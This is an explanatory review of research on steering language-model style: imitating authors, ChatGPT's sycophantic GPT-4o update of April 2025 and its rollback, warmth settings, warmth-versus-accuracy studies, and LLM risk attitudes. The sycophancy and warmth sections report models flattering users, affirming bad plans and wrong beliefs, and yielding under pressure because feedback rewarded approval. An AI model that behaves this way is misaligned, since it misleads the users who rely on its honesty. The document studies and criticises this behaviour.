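A prompt can ask for a certain level of humour or formality by name. An author's style is harder to specify because it mixes many attributes, such as sentence rhythm, favourite words and what a narrator leaves unsaid, and few of them have names. A prompt can still describe the style in general terms or include samples of it, and a developer can go further by fine-tuning a model on the author's books. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning in a preregistered experiment, meaning they filed their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

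### Trained writers against AI

The researchers chose 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and had people and AI models write excerpts of up to 450 words in each author's style. The people were 28 writers, nearly all from leading US creative writing programmes, who earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024.

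Writers and models received the same prompt, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and an account of what the new excerpt should contain. Five doctoral students of English literature helped choose the excerpts and wrote the style descriptions, so the prompt was about as careful a guide to the style as anyone is likely to write in practice.

For the fine-tuning condition, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn these descriptions back into the author's text. They left the passages that the writers and models had to emulate out of the training data.

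Readers then chose between a human excerpt and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they picked the better written excerpt. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and picked the excerpt that better captured the author's voice. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates recruited online served as general readers. The two groups together made 10,920 judgments.

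### How fine-tuning changed the result

The study reports these judgments as odds ratios. If p is the probability that a reader picks the AI excerpt, the odds of that choice are p ÷ (1 − p), and the odds of picking the human excerpt are (1 − p) ÷ p. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

odds ratio = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) ÷ p]

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio above 1 means readers preferred the AI. If readers pick the AI 74% of the time, the odds are 2.85 for the AI and 0.35 for the human, and the ratio is about 8. Readers with that ratio chose the AI nearly three times as often as the human, not eight times. The table shows each ratio with the matching share of choices for the AI.

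| Readers and question | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Experts strongly preferred the human imitations to those from prompted models, but preferred the AI imitations after the models were fine-tuned. General readers had no clear preference on style between the human imitations and those from prompted models. This probably doesn't mean that the prompted models imitated as well as the writers did, because many general readers may not have been able to tell which imitation was closer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with each other about style was only 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the experts.

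The two conditions differed in more than whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned. The fine-tuned models were all versions of GPT-4o and imitated only the 30 living authors, while the prompted imitations came from three models and covered all 50 authors. Fine-tuning also used an author's complete works, while prompting used 20 excerpts.

Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and it never flagged a human excerpt. The more AI-like Pangram scored a prompted excerpt, the worse the excerpt did with experts. Fine-tuning largely removed this penalty. General readers were much less sensitive to how AI-like the writing was.

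Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz as independent support for their results. More than 86,000 readers took it, and 54% preferred the AI passages. But according to the quiz's instructions, quoted in the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026), the AI wrote its version of each passage "using its own voice". The quiz therefore did not test imitation, though it suggests that many readers like the way AI writes by default.

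*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a follow-up, reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were prompted and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. Both figures are further from 50% than the table implies for quality, possibly because the paper counts each pair by the majority vote of its expert judges. The follow-up has the same numbers of expert writers, authors and models as the first study and appears to draw on the same contest, so it is not an independent replication.

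It does add 131 lay judges, who consistently preferred the AI, and an analysis of readers' reasons. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity. Experts discussed narrative voice, imagery, syntax and how well an excerpt conveyed a character's inner life. The experts could evidently say a good deal about why one excerpt was better, even though the models had not written the better excerpt when prompted with an expert description of the style. In later interviews with 21 of the writers, many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

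### Imitating ordinary writers

A model has probably seen a great deal by and about Margaret Atwood during training, but it is unlikely to know how a particular florist writes emails. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, could imitate 400 everyday authors: 50 journalists, 150 writers of work emails, 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers. They gave each model five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, then asked it to write that text in the person's style. They didn't describe the style to the model.

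The researchers scored the results in four ways. An attribution model predicted the author from all the candidates in the same genre, and a prediction counted as correct if the right author was among the model's top five. A verification model predicted whether the imitation and the original text had the same author. A third measure compared the imitation with a statistical profile of each author's vocabulary, syntax and punctuation. The fourth used GPTZero, an AI detector, to classify whether a person had written the imitation.

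The table gives three of these scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash, first with only the summary and then with five samples as well.

| Genre | Right author in top five | Same author as the original | Judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 88% → 92% | 94% → 97% | 0% → 20% |
| Email | 29% → 60% | 86% → 96% | 2% → 54% |
| Forums | 19% → 36% | 53% → 66% | 1% → 21% |
| Blogs | 20% → 44% | 10% → 21% | 1% → 19% |

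Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a person's style in news and email but struggle in blogs and forums. The news result is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems, because Gemini's articles passed the verification test 94% of the time even without samples of the journalist's writing. Passing must therefore depend largely on subject matter and newspaper conventions. The email result is better evidence, because providing samples doubled the rate of correct attribution.

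The statistical profiles also complicate the conclusion about blogs. In a smaller test with three of the models, 83% of the imitated blog posts were closer to the right author's profile than to anyone else's, about the same as the 82% for the bloggers' own posts. For news the figure was only 60%. The models may have reproduced a blogger's countable habits while missing whatever the verification model had learned to recognise.

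Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text lowered attribution accuracy, which fell from 69% to 36% for email. Wang and colleagues suggest that similar samples show too little of the range of a person's writing. This would fit Polanyi's point about teaching by example, since five emails about one contract don't show a model which features come from the writer and which from the contract.

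Newer models are not clearly better. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave each of six models three product reviews by one Amazon customer and asked for a review of a different kind of product in the same style. They chose 100 customers whose writing was unusually consistent, which should make imitation easier. An imitation counted as a success if a program that measures stylistic distance placed it as close to the customer's reviews as two texts by the same person usually are. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded in 1.5% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5%.

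Gemini 3 Pro reached 32.5%, but largely by copying. Gupta and Ishihara found that, under each prompt, about 700 sentences in its reviews exactly matched sentences in the samples, compared with 58 matches between different reviews by the same customers. Copying improved the score because they measured distance from the same reviews that were in the prompt. The other models mostly repeated an author's favourite phrases less than the author did.

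Gupta and Ishihara also tested a longer prompt that told the models which features of style to attend to and not to copy. It brought four of the models slightly closer to the target, made almost no difference to GPT-5.2 and made Grok clearly worse. Each model kept its own recognisable style, whichever customer it was imitating. A classifier using word choice alone could identify the writer of a review, whether one of the six models or a person, with 87% accuracy.

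### The style a model falls back on

This default style also appears when a model only revises someone else's text. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style. All three models shifted each feature in the same direction. On average, the rewritten stories had 31% fewer contractions, 9% fewer first-person pronouns, longer words and 67% more commas. The shifts were about as large when the prompt was only to "rewrite" the story.

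Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average shift by 32%. The instruction worked better on what the models added than on what they removed. It roughly halved the increase in emotional words, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and small grammatical words such as "the" and "of" by only 10% to 15%. The prompt included the original story, so the models had a sample of the voice as well as the instruction.

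A model may not pick up a person's style unless someone asks it to. For *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), researchers had a model draft texts such as apology letters from people's own notes. Drafts for different people were at least as similar in style as drafts for the same person.

Part of this default comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor, or base model, into an assistant. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu et al., 2026) compared four versions of one 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo, from the base model through three later stages of training. Each version continued thousands of stories from *The New Yorker*, and others from a writing workshop and a self-publishing site. From one *New Yorker* story to the next, the base model's style varied about six times as much as the human authors' did, while the final model's varied about half as much as theirs. The large difference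 in style between *New Yorker* stories and the other two sources also almost disappeared in the final model's continuations. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) likewise found that a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall to the variation in human writing.

But base models have habits of their own. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 base, instruction-tuned and frontier models with human writing on 24 features and found that the models diverged from it on about 20 features on average. All of them overused "However" at the start of a sentence, for example. Assistant training did not reduce the divergence. The details of the default style also depend on the model and the task. The 13 models used em dashes at about a fifth of the human rate, whereas van Nuenen's rewritten stories contained more than four times as many dashes as the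 originals.

### What fine-tuning contributes

Fine-tuning may have helped Chakrabarty and colleagues' models by giving them information about an author that 20 excerpts and a description could not convey. Or it may have weakened the assistant's default style, which had been masking what GPT-4o had already learned about the author. If so, the failure under prompting was a steerability gap in Vafa and colleagues' sense, because the model could already produce a good imitation but the prompt did not elicit it.

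The main evidence for the second explanation is that the amount of training text made almost no difference. The correlation between the size of an author's works and the improvement from fine-tuning was below 0.1. If a lack of information about the author had limited the models, one might expect fine-tuning to have helped more for prolific authors. But the study's cost figures suggest that even the smallest training run covered nearly a million tokens, and the largest about 11 million. A model may need far less than that to learn a style. All 30 authors could therefore have had enough text that more would not have helped, and the result would then fit either explanation.

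The fall in AI detection is equally ambiguous, since a model that had learned to write like Han Kang would also stop sounding like an assistant. The researchers tried to identify which features of AI writing put experts off. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between detectability and experts' preferences when models were prompted, but almost none of it after fine-tuning. So fine-tuning removed a fault that experts disliked, but clichés explain only a small part of their dislike.

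The style judgments suggest that fine-tuning did more than remove the AI's default style. Readers compared each excerpt with the author's original, and losing clichés wouldn't be enough to make a text resemble Rushdie rather than Atwood. Fine-tuning also increased how often experts chose the AI's excerpts, by more for style than for quality. The model's information about the particular author could have come from its original training or from the fine-tuning.

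To separate the two explanations, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model for each author, one on that author's works and the other on the same amount of text by a mixture of other literary authors. Both copies would then receive the original prompt with its 20 excerpts, and expert readers would compare their imitations with a passage that neither copy had seen in fine-tuning. If the two copies did equally well, the benefit would come from removing the default style. If the first copy did better, the difference would show how much the author's own books add. Researchers could also train copies on smaller and smaller samples of the author's work to find out how much text a model needs.

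Jung and An (2026), in *SeenRef*, ran a small version of this experiment with comments from Korean Wikipedia's discussion pages. For each of 294 people, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on up to eight of the person's comments by training an adapter, a small set of added parameters that leaves the original ones unchanged. The model then rewrote another of the person's comments from a list of that comment's main points. Jung and An compared the result with what the model wrote with an adapter trained on someone else's comments and with no adapter.

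A program trained to recognise authorship rated text from the person's own adapter as closest to that person's other comments, followed by text from the other person's adapter and then text from the unadapted model, so training on the wrong person still gave part of the benefit. Jung and An also trained one adapter on many people's comments and then trained it further on a single person's. The second step did not bring the wording any closer to the original comment. They conclude that much of the improvement came from learning how people generally write on these pages.

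Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right, at least for short comments. The result may not apply to novels, because comments on the same site share a tone that a model can learn from any commenter, while literary authors differ more from one another. Jung and An also used only automatic scores, with no human readers.

Those scores can be misleading. Jung and An found that a fine-tuned model's output appeared much closer to the author when they compared it with a comment from the model's training set than when they used comments the model had not seen. This happened even with models that rarely reproduced their training texts word for word. Chakrabarty and colleagues' style test was less vulnerable to this problem because they had excluded the original passages from the fine-tuning data.

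Jung and An also report the most favourable recent result for prompting. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol the same eight comments in a prompt and could not detect a difference in authorship score between its imitations and the fine-tuned model's. GPT-6.1 Sol's wording was closer to the original comments, although it may have seen them during training. A strong model with a prompt can therefore match a much smaller fine-tuned model on this task. However, most of the slightly older models in Gupta and Ishihara's study almost never passed for the person they were imitating. Neither study used literary prose or human judges, so it is still unknown whether experts would prefer a trained writer's imitation to one from a current model with a good prompt.

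## Warmth and flattery in ChatGPT

An assistant's default tone affects far more people than any one user's prompt, and it can change unintentionally. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong.

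### How feedback changed the tone

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

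OpenAI had not instructed the model to flatter users, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The change came from reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

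With only two signals, the score of a reply would be

score = w × (primary signal) + (1 − w) × (user feedback)

where w is the weight on the primary signal. Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. A frank reply gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from user feedback, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.7, the frank reply wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If w is 0.6, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse which reply the training encourages.

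These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights, but the company believes something similar happened. In its early assessment, the new signal combined with changes to memory and training data to weaken the primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

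Other research supports the idea that such feedback rewards flattery. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reviews a study in *Science* that evaluated 11 models and ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, participants preferred the sycophantic models even when those models gave bad advice.

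Rewarding a model for one style can also change its replies when nobody has requested that style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to its "Nerdy" personality, an optional style whose system prompt asked for "playful use of language". The reward signal for this personality tended to favour replies that mentioned these creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress such mentions.

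### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the existing version. The users seemed to like the update. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just become a training signal, so a model that had learned to earn approval was likely to do well on it.

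OpenAI's staff also spend time talking to each new model, which they informally call "vibe checks". Some of these expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned partly about its tone and style, but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, and released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison agreed, and considered the biggest mistake to be letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests override the vibe checks (Willison, 2025).

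The testers sensed the problem much as people in Polanyi's example read a mood from a face. However, the episode doesn't show that sycophancy is impossible to measure. OpenAI had a word for it and a written rule against it, and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, but the company had no test for it before release. It began adding one after the rollback. PCW Plus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, gives later figures from OpenAI's targeted tests, in which the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5. The testers' impressions were most valuable before anyone had decided what to measure. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release on the basis of such impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

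### From one default to a set of settings

OpenAI also concluded that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference", however well tested. It promised users more control, including a choice of personalities.

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o later in 2025, users complained that it was less conversational and friendly, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). These may not have been the people who had objected to flattery in April, and someone can want a warm reply without wanting a flattering one. Either way, OpenAI could not resolve both complaints by turning a single default up or down.

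On 19 December 2025, OpenAI introduced settings for four attributes, each with the options "More", "Default" and "Less". OpenAI's current help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, describes the effects of the same four.

| Setting | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | Sounds kinder, more sincere and friendly | Sounds more neutral, but is just as long and complete |
| Enthusiastic | Shows more excitement and curiosity | Sounds calmer, but is just as long and complete |
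| Headers and lists | Uses more headers, lists and tables where they help | Relies more on paragraphs |
| Emojis | Uses slightly more | Uses few in casual replies and none in informational ones |

The page also shows a sample reply for each option. The reply to a request for job interview tips begins "You've got this" when ChatGPT is set to more warmth, and "Preparation should include company research" when it is set to less.

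Four settings with three options each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, so a user's choice conveys at most log₂ 81, or about 6.3 bits. Users can also choose the default base style or one of six others (Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical), which raises the total to 567 combinations, or 9.1 bits, slightly less than two letters picked at random from the alphabet. By comparison, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, users can write up to 1,500 characters of free text on the free and cheapest paid plans, and 5,000 on the others.

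The settings work alongside the base style, custom instructions and any memories that ChatGPT has saved about the user. OpenAI doesn't give a fixed order of priority, but it warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious replies, or an instruction in a conversation may override or weaken the chosen base style. The base style also doesn't necessarily carry over to emails, code or other content that the user asks ChatGPT to produce, so the florist who selects "Friendly" may still have to describe the tone of a letter to a customer.

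### What the settings add

With a setting, users do not have to find words for what they want. A setting also offers the same choice every time, whereas someone who types "be a bit warmer" today may phrase it differently tomorrow. And a vendor can train a model to respond to a particular setting, as OpenAI did for the Nerdy personality, but could not do so for every sentence users might write.

But the settings are coarse. If warmth has eight distinguishable levels and the florist wants level six, "Default" might give level four and "More" level seven. A three-way setting conveys at most 1.6 bits of information, only slightly more than the 1.4 bits in "warm but not gushing".

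OpenAI also decides which attributes get a setting. None of the four settings adjusts how readily ChatGPT disagrees with the user, although that was the problem in April 2025. The closest option is the Candid style, which is meant to give honest feedback but also brings less small talk and more encouragement. A user who wants only the honest feedback has to ask for it in words.

Finally, "More" and "Less" are relative to a default that can change. *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model more conversational in June 2026. Someone who had already selected more warmth could then have received a different tone without changing the setting. Options can also disappear, as Nerdy did. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it was popular but still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy,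 according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

OpenAI has also changed its written description of ChatGPT's default style. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default style of an earlier version as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October 2026 version drops most style rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the cuts, arguing that passages about kindness and loving humanity were never merely stylistic.

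### Whether warmth costs accuracy

OpenAI tells users that a personality "only guides how ChatGPT communicates" and doesn't change what it can do. Controlled studies cast some doubt on this separation between tone and content.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The training data was 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations whose replies GPT-4o had rewritten to be warmer without changing their meaning. They then asked the original and warm models questions with verifiable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

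The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. Warm training raised errors by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026), the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a question about whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

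Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies, to check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect. Depending on the model and conditions, errors rose by up to 3 points or fell by up to 13. They concluded that the warm style was probably responsible. Putting the warmth instructions in a system prompt also tended to reduce accuracy, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

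The result may depend on how the paper defines warmth, which covers many kinds of behaviour. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), lists the behaviours that GPT-4o was to add, including reassurance, an informal style and "validating their feelings". A model that learns to validate feelings may go on to validate beliefs, so a definition without this element might have done less harm.

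Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the study lacked a neutral control, in which models train on the conversations with their original replies. They ran this comparison on three small models, using 15,870 conversations from the same source. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on three tests that both studies used, first for neutral training and then for warm training.

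| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −9, −9 | −9, −6 | −3, −2 |
| Trivia | −2, −6 | −5, −9 | −14, −5 |
| Medicine | −2, −3 | −3, −4 | −10, −9 |

The average loss is 6.3 points after neutral training and 5.9 after warm training, so warmth did not increase the average loss. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

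Both studies may be right. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on models with at least 32 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only models with about 8 billion, and models that small may lose accuracy from almost any extra training. Neither control is perfect. Cold training may itself improve accuracy, which would exaggerate the accuracy lost through warm training. In the neutral comparison, only the warm replies had been rewritten, so the warm and neutral replies may differ in quality as well as tone.

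Shi and colleagues' own data also suggest that training for warmth can make models less honest. In a second experiment, they trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. This time, warm training changed accuracy on the three tests above by at most 3 points. But honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Versions that learned a tone to suit each kind of task, such as a firm one for correcting users, scored higher on honesty in all three cases.

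Warmth can apparently be separated from compliance to some extent. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that made every model tested warmer and safer, with a modest loss on a test of general knowledge. The paper suggests that ordinary warmth training does harm when the directions for warmth and compliance in a model's activations overlap, so that training for warmth also increases compliance.

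None of these studies tested ChatGPT's warmth setting. The nearest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini. Telling the model to be warm in every reply reduced its trivia accuracy from 73.2% to 62.0%. Telling it to be warm on emotional matters and direct on factual ones produced the best trivia score of the eight prompts, but none of them reduced sycophancy much. ChatGPT's warmth setting doesn't let users treat emotional and factual matters differently, but they can write a custom instruction that does.

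## Risk tolerance in gambles and card games

Economists can express risk tolerance in dollars, whereas warmth has no unit. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that someone values as much as the gamble. For example, an even chance of $100 or nothing pays $50 on average. Someone who would swap it for any sure amount above $40, but not for less, has a certainty equivalent of $40. A certainty equivalent below the average payout indicates risk aversion, and one above it indicates a taste for risk.

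"Be somewhat risk-averse" doesn't specify how far below $50 the certainty equivalent should be. Economists often describe the degree of risk aversion with a utility function, a formula for how much someone values a given sum. A common one is

u(x) = x^(1−r) ÷ (1 − r)

where x is the amount of money and r is the degree of risk aversion. At r = 0, every extra dollar is worth as much as the last. Between 0 and 1, each extra dollar is worth a little less, so the chance of a large win doesn't fully make up for the chance of getting nothing. The certainty equivalent c of the even chance has to satisfy u(c) = ½u(100) + ½u(0), which gives

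c = 100 × (½)^(1 ÷ (1 − r))

The result is $50 at r = 0, about $40 at r = 0.25 and $25 at r = 0.5. Either of the last two could reasonably count as "somewhat risk-averse", but they lead to different decisions. If someone offers to buy the gamble for $30, an agent should refuse at r = 0.25 and accept at r = 0.5.

Even an exact value of r does not fully specify how much risk the agent should take. The calculation above treats the $100 as the person's only money. If the person has $10,000 in savings and the agent counts it as part of x, the certainty equivalent at r = 0.5 rises from $25 to $49.94, close to the risk-neutral value of $50. The formula also may not fit the person. At r = 0.25, a 5% chance of $100 is worth $1.84, so the agent should prefer a sure $5. But a cautious investor may still buy lottery tickets. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) explain in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large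 Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* that people tend to seek risk when a gain is unlikely and avoid it when a gain is likely, and that they do the reverse for losses.

### Default attitudes to risk

Studies disagree about how models behave when the prompt doesn't mention risk. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) tested six small models with a 13-question test that financial planners use. One question offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. Riskier answers score more points. A total of 18 or less counts as low risk tolerance, 23 to 28 as average and 33 or more as high.

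| Model | No mention of risk | Cautious prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, assistant | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 8B version) | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 |

All six models were about average by default, and every one moved in the requested direction. The two assistant models moved furthest. With cautious prompts, the Llama assistant came within two points of 13, the lowest possible score. This may have been a proportionate response, because the prompts described extreme cases, such as a retiree who could not afford any losses, and none asked for moderate caution. Wang, Li and Chen conclude that prompts adjust a model's risk attitude qualitatively rather than quantitatively.

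*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) describes the models' default behaviour as conservative. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as sellers in an auction and chose a reserve price, the lowest price they would accept, from 0 to 100. A high reserve can bring in more money but risks losing the sale. The models' average reserves ranged from 16 for GPT-4o to 23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 27 for people in the same task. Telling the models to be risk-seeking raised their reserves, while telling them to be risk-averse barely changed the reserves, which suggests that the models were already cautious.

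Some of this apparent caution may come from misunderstanding the auction. With only one bidder, no second bid can push the price up, so the item sells at the reserve. GPT-4o still set an average reserve of about 2 in this case.

The same models did not look especially cautious in a second task, which resembles a florist's decision about how many roses to order for Valentine's Day. They had to order stock before they knew the demand, which could be anything from 0 to 300 with equal probability. The order that maximises expected profit is

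q = 300 × (1 − cost ÷ price)

If a rose costs $1 and sells for $4, the florist should order 225 to maximise profit. A risk-averse florist would order fewer, to avoid being left with unsold flowers. By default, the models ordered close to the profit-maximising quantity. In this task, instructing them to be risk-averse did lower their orders.

GPT-4o also appeared cautious in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* by Song, Liu and colleagues (2025). They gave GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of 1,307 people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and had the models predict each person's choices between lotteries. Both models' predictions were more cautious than the people's real choices, and GPT-4o's were less accurate than o1-mini's. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, prompts in Chinese produced less accurate predictions than prompts in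 English. However, the models were answering as other people, so their choices may reflect assumptions about those people. The prompt also told the models to compare the expected income with the potential risks, which may have encouraged caution.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because each study used a different standard of comparison. A model can score as average on a financial planner's scale and still choose more cautiously than a particular group of people. Some models may have no single risk attitude to measure. Wang, Li and Chen also gave their models thousands of choices between pairs of gambles and tried to predict their choices with about ten kinds of utility function. The best function predicted 94% of the Llama assistant's choices but only 60% of the DeepSeek model's, when guessing would predict about 50%. The models in all three studies date from 2024 and early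 2025, and later versions may have different defaults.

### Giving the model a price

A user could avoid the vagueness of "somewhat" by stating a certainty equivalent. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested something close to this in *Engineering Simplicity*. Their risk-averse prompt told a model that it would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. The risk-neutral and risk-seeking prompts gave prices of $5 and $6. In the utility function above, a certainty equivalent of $4 corresponds to an r of about 0.24.

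The four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B) then bid in auctions with three bidders. Each bidder knew what the item was worth to them, between $0 and $49. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Under these rules it is best to bid one's own value, whatever one's attitude to risk. Suppose the item is worth $30 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is $25. Bids of $26 and $30 both win the item for $25, while a bid of $24 loses it and misses a $5 gain. Bidding low therefore doesn't make the auction any safer, and a bidder who follows the $4 instruction correctly should still bid $30.

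The risk-averse prompt lowered the models' bids from an average of $2.67 below their value to $4.71 below. The risk-neutral prompt reduced the gap to $1.82. The risk-seeking prompt made Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $8.40 too much on average but had less effect on the other three models. In a second task, where the best strategy was to rank four schools honestly, the risk-averse prompt raised the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 4.2% to about 19%.

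The drop in bids is large, but it rests on only four models and was not significant in a check that treated each model as a single observation. If the drop is real, it shows that a sentence containing a price can strongly change what a model does. It doesn't show that the models took on the attitude the price describes, because that attitude gives no reason to bid less. They seem to have treated risk aversion as a general instruction to hold back. Zhu, Shah and Parkes did not ask the models to price other gambles, which would have shown whether $4 for a $10 toss led to about $40 for a $100 toss.

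An explanation of the rules worked better than a risk attitude. When the prompt pointed out that a bid determines whether the bidder wins and not what the bidder pays, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. (This figure counts bids that were too high as well as too low.)

### Showing the model choices

A user could also show the model examples of the choices they want. Wang, Li and Chen put up to 40 examples in the prompt, all following a chosen utility function, such as one with an r of 0.71. They then tested whether the model would follow the same function when choosing between new gambles. Adding examples did not improve its accuracy.

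Fine-tuning on such choices worked much better. The more successful of two methods trained the model to prefer the option that the utility function favoured. Accuracy on new gambles ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model and the function. It could not reach 100% because the researchers had made the target choices partly random. On a questionnaire about several kinds of risk, the fine-tuned models differed mainly in their answers about money, and much less on health, recreation, ethics and social life. Someone who wants an assistant to be careful with both money and medical advice may therefore need training examples of both.

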